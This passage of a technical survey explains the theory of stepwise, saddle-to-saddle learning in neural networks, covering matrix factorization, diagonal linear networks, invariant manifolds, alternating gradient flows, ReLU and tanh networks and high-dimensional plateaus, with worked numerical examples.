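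### Growing the rank one column at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, had described nearly the same sequence as an explicit procedure, greedy low-rank learning. They consider a symmetric matrix W with no negative eigenvalues, write it as UUᵀ, and train U to minimize a convex cost f(W). Their procedure has four steps:

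1. Start with W = 0, so that U has no columns.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(W). Its eigenvector is the direction in which a small addition to W lowers the cost fastest.
3. Stop if this eigenvalue is not positive, because W is then optimal.
4. Otherwise add a tiny column to U in that direction, run gradient descent on all the columns until it stops, and go back to step 2.

Gradient descent changes the old columns as well as the new one, so the network can revise what it learned in earlier rounds.

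Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow from very small weights follows this procedure through its first round, provided that the largest eigenvalue at the origin is positive and unique. For later rounds, they must also assume that training arrives at each saddle with a nonzero component along the relevant eigenvector. Jacot and colleagues identify the same gap about direction.

The theorem also bounds how quickly gradient flow approaches the procedure's path as the initial W shrinks. If the two largest eigenvalues at the origin are μ₁ and μ₂, the distance between the paths shrinks at least as fast as the initial size of W raised to the power (μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂). With eigenvalues of 4 and 2, the power is 1/5, so making the bound ten times tighter requires an initial W that is 10⁵ times smaller. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9, the power is 1/21, and W must be 10²¹ times smaller for the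 same improvement. Actual runs may do better than the bound.

The procedure also contradicts a 2017 conjecture by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Li and colleagues constructed a 4-by-4 matrix completion problem in which a rank-2 matrix has the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Gradient flow instead finds a rank-1 matrix whose nuclear norm is 20,002. In this problem, the order in which training goes through the ranks determines the solution.

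### How small the weights must be

In the limit, even two-layer modes of strengths 1 and 0.9 are learned in separate steps, although the logistic formula shows these steps merging in any realistic run. Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself. Theorists usually divide time by log(1/α) to keep the waits finite, and in this rescaled time each rise shrinks to an instant. The steps in these theorems are therefore discrete partly because the limit was taken.

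According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019), a 2019 paper by Gauthier Gidel, Francis Bach and Simon Lacoste-Julien showed that a linear network learns its singular values one at a time in the limit of infinitesimal initial weights. Gissin and colleagues extended this to weights of finite size and worked out how small they have to be, using a toy model in which the strength of each mode is a single weight raised to the power N, where N is the depth.

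They count two modes as learned incrementally if, at some moment, the stronger one has almost reached its target while the weaker one has barely begun. Suppose that "almost" means 90 percent and "barely" means 10 percent, and that the weaker mode has strength 1. Direct calculation from their equation then gives the largest starting values that satisfy the definition:

| Ratio of strengths | Two layers: product (single weight) | Three layers: product (single weight) |
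|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 (0.03) | 0.014 (0.24) |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ (6 × 10⁻¹¹) | 0.00009 (0.045) |

More generally, Gissin and colleagues prove that as the ratio r approaches 1, the largest allowed starting value shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) with two layers, but only as a power of r − 1 with three or more. They also derive a similar exponential condition for two-layer gradient descent with a finite, sufficiently small learning rate.

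Li and colleagues found a related benefit of depth in full matrices. If a rank-1 solution exists, a network with three or more layers that starts from α times the identity matrix comes within a distance of order α of that solution. They estimate that a two-layer network's distance from rank 1 is at least about α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁). For α = 10⁻⁶ and μ₂/μ₁ = 1/2, these distances are about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Their proof covers only the first round. In their simulations of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, with 30 percent of the entries visible, deeper networks also passed much closer to the later saddles.

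### Diagonal networks, where the whole sequence is proved

A diagonal linear network gives each input its own pair of weights, u and v, and predicts

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ⋯ + β_d x_d, with β_i = u_i v_i

This is ordinary linear regression with every coefficient written as a product. Each hidden unit takes only one input, but the coefficients of correlated inputs still affect each other through the shared error. At each saddle, the network fits the data as well as it can using some subset of the inputs, and the coefficients of the other inputs are zero.

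Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved the full sequence of saddles for a version with β_i = u_i²/4. Let r_i measure how strongly input i goes together with the target, and M_ij how strongly inputs i and j go together. Under gradient flow,

dβ_i/dt = β_i (r_i − Σ_j M_ij β_j)

Biologists use equations of this form to model interacting populations. Berthier assumes that every r_i is positive and that no two inputs are positively correlated. Each coefficient then only grows, so an input that has switched on stays on.

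A small example shows how much correlations between inputs can affect learning. Two inputs have r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0.1, M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = −0.8, and both coefficients start at ε. The numbers below come from direct calculation, with time in units of log(1/ε). Near the origin, the coefficients grow exponentially at rates 1 and 0.1. The first becomes visible at time 1 and settles at β₁ = 1, which lowers the loss by 0.5. The second then grows at rate 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and becomes visible at time 2. The coefficients then jump to 3 and 2.5, and the loss falls by a further 1.125.

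When inputs are correlated, the early steps are not necessarily the most important. Here the second step is more than twice as large as the first, and it also triples a coefficient that the network had apparently finished learning. In Berthier's simulation with four inputs, the last input to become active caused the largest drop in the loss.

### A coefficient that switches off again

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) removed the restriction on correlations. Their only condition on the inputs is general position, which rules out certain exact coincidences and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. They prove that, as the initial scale α goes to zero, gradient flow jumps between saddles that a short algorithm can compute in advance.

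The algorithm keeps a score between −1 and 1 for each input. The score records how far the coefficient has grown, on a logarithmic scale, from its tiny initial size toward a visible one. All scores start at zero, and each round has three parts:

1. While the network sits at a saddle, each score changes at a constant rate, equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that coefficient.
2. When a new score reaches 1 or −1, the network leaves the saddle.
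3. It jumps to the coefficients with the lowest loss that agree with the scores. An input with a score of 1 may have a positive coefficient or zero, and one with a score of −1 may have a negative coefficient or zero. All other coefficients must be zero.

The rounds end when the loss can fall no further. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples, the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2, with M₁₁ = 1, M₁₂ = 0.2 and M₂₂ = 0.1. This gives r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.16. If the loss is half the summed squared error and time is in units of log(1/α), the run looks like this:

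| Time | β₁ | β₂ | Loss | Scores at the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1 and 0.8 |
| 5 to 6.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 and 1 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 | −1 and 1 |
| after 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 | — |

The first input switches on with the wrong sign because it is positively correlated with the second input, which the network is not yet using. At time 6.7 both scores are 1, so neither coefficient can be negative and the network cannot jump to the correct solution. It jumps instead to the best solution allowed, which sets the first coefficient back to zero. The first input's score must then fall from 1 to −1, which makes the third plateau the longest. The coefficient then returns with the correct sign.

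The number of active inputs goes from 0 to 1 in the first jump, stays at 1 in the second, and rises to 2 in the third. Tracking only this number would miss the second jump, which accounts for 77 percent of the fall in the loss. Even in a network this simple, counting features can miss part of the learning, because a network can replace one feature with another in a single jump.

### The effect of earlier steps on later ones

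The scores carry over from one saddle to the next, so the next input to switch on is not always the one that would now reduce the loss fastest. Suppose three inputs have r = (1, 0.9, 0.1), M₁₂ = 0.7, M₁₃ = −0.2, M₂₃ = 0 and every M_ii = 1. The first input switches on at time 1, when the scores of the other two are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss now falls faster along the third input (slope 0.3) than along the second (slope 0.2). But the second reaches a score of 1 after another 0.5 units of time, while the third would take 3, so the second switches on next.

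Pesme and Flammarion use this feature of their algorithm to reject the common belief that training always leaves a saddle along the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. Their result does not refute Jacot and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns fully connected networks with random starting directions. Those networks can mix directions, whereas growth in one coefficient of a diagonal network cannot spread to another. The result does show that the missing condition on direction is substantial, because the corresponding condition can fail in diagonal networks.

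Pesme and Flammarion show that if the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the correct coefficients are few and well separated in size, the network's coefficients become nonzero one at a time, from largest to smallest, and none returns to zero. In general, they prove only an upper bound on the number of jumps, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the agreement between gradient flow and its limit quickly got worse after each saddle. So even a complete proof of the sequence would not establish how many of the later jumps would be recognizable in a run with a given α.

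### Which steps have proofs

Later papers extend the diagonal case. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves stagewise learning for a wider class of models with diagonal weights, where each stage adds at most one coordinate, but needs stronger assumptions about the path of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proves that its approximate theory of two-layer networks reproduces Pesme and Flammarion's sequence in the limit. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* uses a method from statistical physics to derive a small set of effective equations for gradient flow with very many inputs. It treats incremental learning as one of several behaviours of the same system.

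*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) also cites a 2023 paper by Jin and colleagues as formally establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics in matrix sensing, a generalization of matrix completion in which each measurement is a weighted sum of a matrix's entries. Kumar and Haupt's own theorem covers nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They prove that if training starts close enough to one of certain later saddles, it stays near that saddle for a long time while the small weights turn toward fixed directions. They observed the move to the next saddle only in experiments, and they describe proving the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

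| Setting | First step | Later steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, random start | Proved, with probability 1 up to three layers and at least 1/2 beyond | Conjectured | *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* |
| Matrix factorization, two layers | Proved | Proved if training approaches each saddle from a suitable direction | Li and colleagues |
| Matrix factorization, three or more layers, identity start | Proved | Seen in simulations | Li and colleagues |
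| Diagonal linear networks, no positively correlated inputs | Proved | All proved; inputs only switch on | Berthier |
| Diagonal linear networks, inputs in general position | Proved | All proved; inputs can switch off | Pesme and Flammarion |
| Wider class of models with diagonal weights | Proved under extra assumptions | Proved under extra assumptions | *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* |
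| Deep nonlinear networks with the scaling property | First saddle characterized in the same authors' earlier work | Behaviour near certain saddles proved; moves between them only observed | Kumar and Haupt |

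## Theories for nonlinear networks: one unit at a time, or all together

In a linear network, the rank of a single matrix gives the number of features the network has learned. Nonlinear networks have no such matrix, so theorists count units instead. They share the idea that a wide network can behave for long stretches of training as if it had only a few units, gaining one or a few more with each drop in the loss. Theorems show that the loss landscape makes this possible in most architectures, but there is much less proof that it happens during training.

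### Narrow networks inside wide ones

In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered that the critical points of a narrow two-layer network reappear inside wider ones. Take a network with a single hidden unit that computes 2 tanh(3x), where tanh(z) is a smooth S-shaped curve that is close to z for small z and levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose that the weights 2 and 3 are a critical point for some data set, so the slope of the loss is zero for both. Now split the unit in two:

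2 tanh(3x) = 0.5 tanh(3x) + 1.5 tanh(3x)

The wider network has the same output, so it makes the same errors. The slope for each of its output weights equals the old slope for the weight 2, which was zero. The slope for each of its input weights is the old slope for the weight 3, which was also zero, multiplied by that unit's share of the output (a quarter or three quarters). The wider network is therefore at a critical point too. Any other split would work, so one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of them in the wider one. Fukumizu and Amari also found another construction, which adds a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

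If a single unit cannot fit the data exactly, its best solution corresponds to points in the wider network that are either saddles or local minima. Under mild conditions they are saddles, as they always are in linear networks.

Zhang and colleagues extended the result to any layer that sums the contributions of interchangeable units. In a convolutional network, a unit is a kernel, a small filter that slides across an image. In a transformer, it is an attention head, which selects which parts of the input to draw information from. The argument also works for several layers at once, so it covers deep networks.

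They also added two constructions for particular kinds of unit. The first is for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights doubles its output, so an added unit can be a scaled copy of an old one. The second is for units that are linear in their weights, where an added unit can be a mixture of all the old ones. These additions matter because the saddles that training visited in their simulations came from the zero-unit, scaled-copy and mixture constructions, not from splitting a unit into exact copies.

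### Paths between the saddles

An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. The simplest example is the set in which two units are identical. Identical units receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for every architecture they consider, and that similar manifolds exist for units with zero weights, ReLUs with proportional weights, and linear units whose weights are mixtures of one another.

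On each of these manifolds, the network could compute the same function with at least one fewer unit. For example, if ten ReLUs fall into two groups, each with proportional weights, two ReLUs could replace them, so the network has an effective width of 2. A network is simple in this sense if its effective width is small, which means low rank for a linear network, few kinks in the output for a ReLU network, and few necessary heads for an attention layer.

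The manifolds provide routes from one saddle to the next. If a network is at a saddle with an effective width of 1, and a carefully chosen nudge breaks just one of the constraints on its weights, gradient flow stays on a manifold of effective width 2 until it reaches a critical point there. If two units are still too few, that point is usually the next saddle. An ordinary run gets no such nudge, so something else has to keep it close to the manifold.

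### What lets one part get ahead

Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms that can do this in two-layer networks with small initial weights. Each makes a different part of the network grow much faster than the rest.

In a linear network, directions compete, as in the exact solutions. All the units turn toward the strongest mode together, so it hardly matters which unit started with the largest weights.

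When the function a unit computes is quadratic in its incoming weights, the units themselves compete. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual normalization, is an example. Larger units then grow disproportionately faster, as in the equation

dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t)

Suppose that one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. At t = 99, the first is at 1/(100 − 99) = 1, while the second is at 1/(111.1 − 99), or about 0.083. The first unit was 11 percent larger at the start and is now about 12 times larger. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the second unit would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1, because their ratio would stay constant.

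The initial scale still matters. Starting from 0.010 and 0.009, the second unit reaches 1 about 11 units of time after the first. Growing from 0.1 to 0.9 takes either unit 8.9, so the two rises are barely separate. If both units start ten times smaller, the delay is about 111 and the rise still takes 8.9. (These figures assume that the first unit's growth doesn't change the error that drives the second, which in a real network it would.)

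For quadratic units more generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are random with typical size ε, then when the first unit reaches a size of about 1, the others are still of order ε. The proof uses the simplified equations that hold near the origin, and assumes that the matrix linking the data to the target is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

### Testing the two mechanisms

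Changing the network or the data should have different effects under the two mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on linear networks and linear self-attention, using tasks with three singular values.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect on the loss curve | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
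| Singular values equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorter but still present |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

When many attention heads draw their initial weights from the same distribution, the largest few are closer together than they would be with only a few heads, so the head that starts largest has less of an advantage over the next. A wider attention layer can therefore learn the same components in steps that are less distinct. The row for equal singular values is the clearest evidence for two mechanisms, because features of equal strength are learned together in one architecture and separately in the other.

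In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a run can learn in stages without starting near a saddle. They started linear networks from large, low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. These weights were far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold of low effective width. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. Zhang and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this pattern. So a smooth, rapid start to a loss curve does not rule out steps later in the run.

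They conclude that saddle-to-saddle dynamics requires two conditions. The initial weights must lie near an invariant manifold with too few effective units to fit the data, and the path out of each saddle must closely follow a manifold with only a few more effective units. Large random weights fail the first condition. So does any task that a single unit can solve, because the network can then fit the data without passing a second saddle.

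Zhang and colleagues prove their results about critical points and invariant manifolds for both shallow and deep networks. They prove their results about one part outgrowing the rest only for two-layer networks, using equations simplified near the origin. They then argue heuristically, with support from simulations, that training follows the manifold to the next saddle. Being near an invariant manifold at one moment doesn't guarantee this, because a run that starts slightly off the manifold can drift away from it. Their argument that the same process repeats at later saddles is also heuristic. They offer only conjectures about units that depend on a third or higher power of their weights, and about the type of competition within each layer of a deep network.

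### Predicting the time of each drop

Zhang and colleagues explain why the steps occur, and Kunin and colleagues try to calculate their timing and size. Their method, alternating gradient flows, applies to two-layer networks with small initial weights. It divides the hidden neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which contribute to the output. All the hidden neurons start out dormant.

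During a plateau, the active neurons have stopped changing and the dormant ones are too small to affect the output. The remaining error is therefore almost constant, and each dormant neuron evolves independently of the others. Its utility U is its output times the remaining error, averaged over the data and calculated with its weights rescaled to length 1. A neuron with high utility points in a direction that would help reduce the error.

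Let n be the actual length of a dormant neuron's weight vector. Near zero, its output is proportional to some power κ of n, where κ is 2 for a linear neuron or a ReLU and 3 for a quadratic neuron. With a learning rate of 1, the length grows as

dn/dt = κ n^(κ−1) U

The neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to n^(κ−2), which is much faster relative to the neuron's size when n is small. A dormant neuron therefore turns toward a useful direction before it grows noticeably, which is the nonlinear counterpart of silent alignment.

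The neuron becomes active when n reaches 1. To find this jump time, Kunin and colleagues add up κU over time until the total reaches a threshold that depends only on the neuron's initial length. The threshold is ln(1/n(0)) for κ = 2 and 1/n(0) − 1 for κ = 3. Direct calculation gives these values:

| Initial length n(0) | Threshold for κ = 2 | Threshold for κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
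| 0.005 | 5.3 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

Halving a neuron's initial length from 0.01 raises its threshold by only 15 percent for κ = 2 but doubles it for κ = 3. The same formula reproduces the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found. The order in which neurons activate depends mostly on utility, and so on the data, for κ = 2, but for κ = 3 a neuron with twice the utility of another can still activate later if it starts at less than half the other's length.

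The first neuron to reach its threshold joins the active group. All the active neurons then adjust together, causing the loss to drop until it levels off. The process repeats with the new remaining error, and each dormant neuron keeps the length and direction it has reached. An active neuron can return to zero and become dormant again.

This procedure has been proved to match gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that it also does so for fully connected linear networks, and the conjecture agreed well with simulations on correlated inputs. In the fully connected case, the procedure has to track perpendicular directions, each spread over many neurons, because hidden neurons can be replaced with mixtures of one another without changing the output. Each step adds one direction, which would not appear as a new neuron if the neurons were inspected one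 by one.

### The order of Fourier features

The most detailed prediction from alternating gradient flows for nonlinear networks concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 20, 15 + 8 is 3. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often use this task because trained networks solve it with Fourier features. The networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies and add them by rotating the waves. Experiments had shown that these features form, but not why they form in a particular order.

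Kunin and colleagues take a fixed pattern of p values arranged in a circle, where p is the modulus, and represent each number a by rotating the pattern a places. Given the patterns for a and b, the network must output the pattern for a + b. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, so κ = 3.

Any such pattern is a sum of cosine waves, and its Fourier coefficients give the size of each wave. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights form pure waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient, with suitably matched phases. Utility has no other local maxima, so almost every dormant neuron would end up at this frequency if it had time to finish turning. Once the network has learned a wave, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the next-largest wave becomes the most useful. The theory therefore predicts that the network learns frequencies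 in decreasing order of their coefficients.

In one experiment, a network with 18 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 20, using a pattern made of three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves in that order, and the procedure closely matched the training run. In the theory, each wave contributes its squared coefficient divided by 20 to the loss, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The first step accounts for 76 percent of the total drop and the last for 5 percent. The theory also gives a lower bound on the waiting time, inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient. If the dormant neurons are equally large, halving a coefficient makes the bound eight times as long.

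Each of these steps adds a single feature but several neurons. A group of at least six neurons with the same frequency can learn the wave at that frequency perfectly. The calculation of each drop in the loss assumes that such a group activates all at once, whereas the general procedure activates neurons one at a time. The waiting-time bound also assumes that neurons turn to their final directions instantly. Kunin and colleagues call their result the first complete characterization of training on this task, but because of these simplifications, it is not a proof about gradient flow.

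The predicted order also requires the pattern's coefficients to differ in size. Earlier work on modular addition usually represented each number by a single 1 among zeros. All the nonzero frequencies of that pattern have coefficients of the same size, so the rule about decreasing size gives no order. Differences in the initial weights would then have to determine which frequency the network learns first.

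### ReLU networks

ReLU networks are closer to the networks engineers use, and they have the scaling property that several of the proofs rely on. However, the full sequence of saddles has been proved only in special cases. In 2022, Etienne Boursier, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and Nicolas Flammarion analyzed two-layer ReLU networks with mutually perpendicular training inputs. This is a strong restriction, because the number of such inputs can't exceed the input dimension. Kumar and Haupt list the paper among the formal results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics for specific training data.

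*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how training can leave the saddle at the origin. The loss has no Hessian there, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The paper replaces the Hessian's eigenvectors with escape directions, along which the weights can grow in a straight line away from the origin. The optimal escape direction is the one with the highest speed.

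In a linear network, every layer has rank 1 during the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues found that in the optimal escape direction of a deep ReLU network, layers far from the input have approximately rank 1 and their ReLUs have almost no effect, but the first few layers can have higher rank. They give an example data set for which the first layer has rank 2 and the others have rank 1.

The largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4), up to a constant. This growth is slow, since ℓ^(1/4) is only 2 at layer 16 and 10 at layer 10,000. The guarantee is weaker still once its constants are included. If the optimal speed is half the largest value that the sizes of the inputs and initial gradients allow, direct calculation shows that the theorem does not constrain the ranks of layers before about the 450th. Only experiments can show whether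 real networks come much closer to rank 1 than the theorem guarantees.

Ordinary rank is therefore a poor measure of what a deep ReLU network has learned. Bantzis and colleagues instead propose the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of values the input can be reduced to at an intermediate step while still determining the output. A function has a bottleneck rank of 1 if its output depends only on a single quantity computed from the input, however complicated that quantity is. They conjecture that each later saddle has a higher bottleneck rank. Their theorem covers only the optimal way out of the first saddle, and it does not show that training from a random start finds it.

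Kumar and Haupt's theorem about later saddles concerns points where some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Their earlier work explains why such points are likely. For deep networks with the scaling property, weights near the origin either converge toward a fixed direction or shrink further toward zero. In the directions that normally result, the lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are proportional, so if one set is zero, the other is too. In experiments, both sets became zero for many neurons and stayed there until the network reached its next saddle. Other neurons then started to grow.

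On this basis, Kumar and Haupt built a training method called Neuron Pursuit. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. The method turns the hypothesis about saddles into an explicit procedure and shows that networks can learn this way, but not that ordinary training does the same thing.

### Tanh units, which can't be merged

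Zhang and colleagues give tanh networks as a case where the first stage appears to fit the theory but the rest of the theory fails. tanh(z) is almost equal to z near zero, so the network behaves like a linear one at first. All its units turn toward the same input direction, and its weights become approximately rank 1.

In a linear or ReLU network, units whose weights are positive multiples of one another can merge into a single unit. Tanh units can merge this way only while their weights are small. At z = 0.01, the sum tanh(z) + tanh(2z) and the single unit 3 tanh(z) both equal 0.0300 to four decimal places, but at z = 1 they equal 1.73 and 2.28. Once the weights grow, tanh units whose weight vectors have the same direction but different lengths compute different functions and receive gradients that can push them apart.

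Rank-1 weights in a tanh network therefore do not lie on an invariant manifold of effective width 1. Every network of this kind has invariant manifolds with exactly equal units, but small random weights become proportional to each other, not equal, so the dynamics do not bring the network toward the saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general, and they include a simulation of this case.

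They also simulated a network with the similar-looking activation z tanh(z), which is approximately z² near zero. In this network, the units compete, the slower ones stay close to zero, and the network does move from saddle to saddle. A small change to the activation function can therefore determine whether the steps occur, even with the same data and number of units.

### Several features leaving the first saddle together

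Deep networks with smooth activations like tanh still have a first plateau. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long it lasts and what the network learns as it ends. The theory covers fully connected networks that have a single output and an activation that passes through zero with a positive slope. Besides tanh, this includes GELU and SiLU, which are common in modern networks.

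The proof starts from the imbalance between adjacent layers, which gradient flow conserves in ReLU networks as in linear ones. For other activations σ, Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for the imbalance's rate of change, which depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh, this expression is about −2z³/3 near zero, so its magnitude is less than a millionth when z = 0.01. The layers therefore stay almost balanced throughout the first escape, and the growth of the whole network reduces to that of a single signal.

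Suppose that the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at ordinary size. Let Γ be the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target y times the input x. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- 1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) for r = 3 or more

These formulas match those for deep linear networks, except that the number of small layers replaces the total depth. A ten-layer network with only two small layers has a short, logarithmic wait, like a two-layer network. Adding layers of ordinary size, or changing the width or activation, affects only the constant.

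The main condition is that Γ is nonzero, which means the target must have some linear correlation with the inputs. For example, a target equal to the product of two independent inputs, each positive or negative with equal probability, has none. If Γ is zero, the network may still escape, but by a slower process that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the network's initial output correlates positively with the linear part of the target, which a random start doesn't guarantee.

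Rawal and DeWeese study several features using a target that is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions, each depending on a different direction of the input. For example, the target might have two tanh features with weights 3 and 1 and perpendicular directions, and the inputs might be uncorrelated with equal variance. A linear network with several outputs and sufficiently small initial weights would learn two modes of these strengths in separate steps. But here there is only one output, so the correlation between inputs and target is a single vector, and its component along the first direction is three times its component along the second. The network grows along this vector, so its overlap with the first feature stays about three times its overlap with the second, and it starts learning both features together as it leaves the saddle.

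Features that point in nearly opposite directions can also partly cancel each other. For two features with equal weight and the same kind of inputs, Γ is proportional to the cosine of half the angle between them. At 170 degrees, Γ is about 11 times smaller than at zero, so the first plateau is about 11 times longer, even though neither feature is weaker on its own.

Simulations supported both parts of the theory. Across 18 conditions, predictions of the escape time based on Γ were off by less than 1 percent on average, while predictions that ignored the angles between features were off by 38 to 49 percent. A single constant, fixed in one condition, also gave good predictions for networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The agreement held for full-batch gradient descent and small-batch training as well as gradient flow.

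A linear network with one output also learns along a single direction, so the nonlinearity does not cause joint escape. The linear network can then finish the task with one effective unit, but in the nonlinear case, the linear direction leaves part of the target unexplained. Rawal and DeWeese point out that this remainder could still produce separate steps later, and limit their claim about joint learning to the time before the first escape. With several outputs, the correlation is a matrix, and the features might separate even during that escape.

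The remainder may be hard to see in the loss. Rawal and DeWeese give a formula for the largest share of the loss that growth along the first direction can remove. For tanh features in perpendicular directions and Gaussian inputs of equal variance, direct calculation gives about 93 percent, however many features there are. If the network removed that much before separating the features, all later steps together could remove only the remaining 7 percent. The network might start to learn the remainder before reaching this limit. Even so, a large first drop in the loss is not good evidence that the network has learned just one feature.

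### How universal are the saddles?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the hypothesis that saddle-to-saddle dynamics is universal to a 2025 paper by Ziyin and colleagues and to Kunin and colleagues. Kunin and colleagues are more cautious in their own discussion, where they write that loss curves are not always visibly stepwise and that their method is limited to two-layer networks and may apply only to certain regimes.

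The hypothesis does not hold for all training runs, because runs from large random weights generally don't visit a sequence of saddles. It also has exceptions when the initial weights are small. Tanh networks probably don't go on from the first saddle to the others, linear networks with one output have no second saddle to visit, and linear networks with equally strong modes skip the intermediate saddles.

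A weaker version does hold for every architecture that Zhang and colleagues consider, including tanh networks. Wider networks contain the critical points of narrower ones, as well as invariant manifolds on which the wide network acts like a narrow one. Both depend only on units within a layer being interchangeable, not on the data. The saddles are therefore nearly universal, but whether a training run passes close to them depends on the activation, the data and the initial weights.

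Zhang and colleagues suggest that interchangeable units could also explain stepwise learning curves in recurrent networks and in other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning. Groups of units would start out effectively identical, and each step would make some of them different from the rest. Testing this idea would require measuring the weights, because a stepwise loss curve alone does not show whether the units in a group were ever alike.

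## Plateaus in high dimension: how long the search for a feature takes

In most of the theories so far, training stalls because the weights start small. It can also stall because they point in the wrong direction. Suppose the target depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input space. At a random start, the cosine of the angle between that direction and a neuron's weight vector is typically about 1/√d. For d = 1,000, this is about 0.03, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. A larger initialization scale lengthens the weight vector but does not change this angle.

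### Hidden units that stay alike

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyzes a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network. Each network sums the outputs of a few hidden units with an S-shaped activation, and training changes only the weights into the student's hidden units. The student sees each example once. When the input has very many dimensions, the overlaps between weight vectors determine the average error, so a few differential equations can describe the whole training run.

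In their main example, the student and teacher networks each have three hidden units, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. All three student units first turn toward the sum of the teacher's vectors. Each is then equally similar to every teacher unit, and the error stops falling. Much later, each student unit specializes in a different teacher unit, and the error drops to zero. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary tanh networks to miss the saddle where the units are identical, but here the fixed, equal output weights make every unit follow the same equation.

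For small learning rates, the theory predicts an error of 0.0203 on this plateau. By the same formula, a network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5, so the student removes about 96 percent of that error before any of its units specialize. The start of specialization is hard to detect from the error, because the initial differences between units do not change it to first order.

These differences grow exponentially, so the length of the plateau depends on how small they are at the start. Saad and Solla's example uses initial overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², which a random start would typically produce only with about 10²⁴ inputs. Calculated from their growth rate with a learning rate of 0.1, growth from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 takes about 5,500 examples per input, while growth to 0.1 from 0.03, the typical overlap with 1,000 inputs, takes about 250. The long plateau in their example is therefore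 partly a result of its extremely symmetric start.

The three units specialize together, in one drop. When the teacher's units differ in importance, Saad and Solla instead find a sequence of escapes, in order of importance. As with the modes of a linear network, the number of steps depends on differences within the task.

The plateau also depends on the training method. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada studied natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output. In the limit of a low learning rate, it had no plateau in the same kind of network. Ordinary gradient descent did have a plateau, and it took longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors were more correlated.

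### The information exponent

Saad and Solla's student finds the average teacher direction quickly because the target correlates with a linear function of the inputs. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how long the search takes when there is no such correlation. In one of their main examples, the label is

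y = f(v · x) + noise

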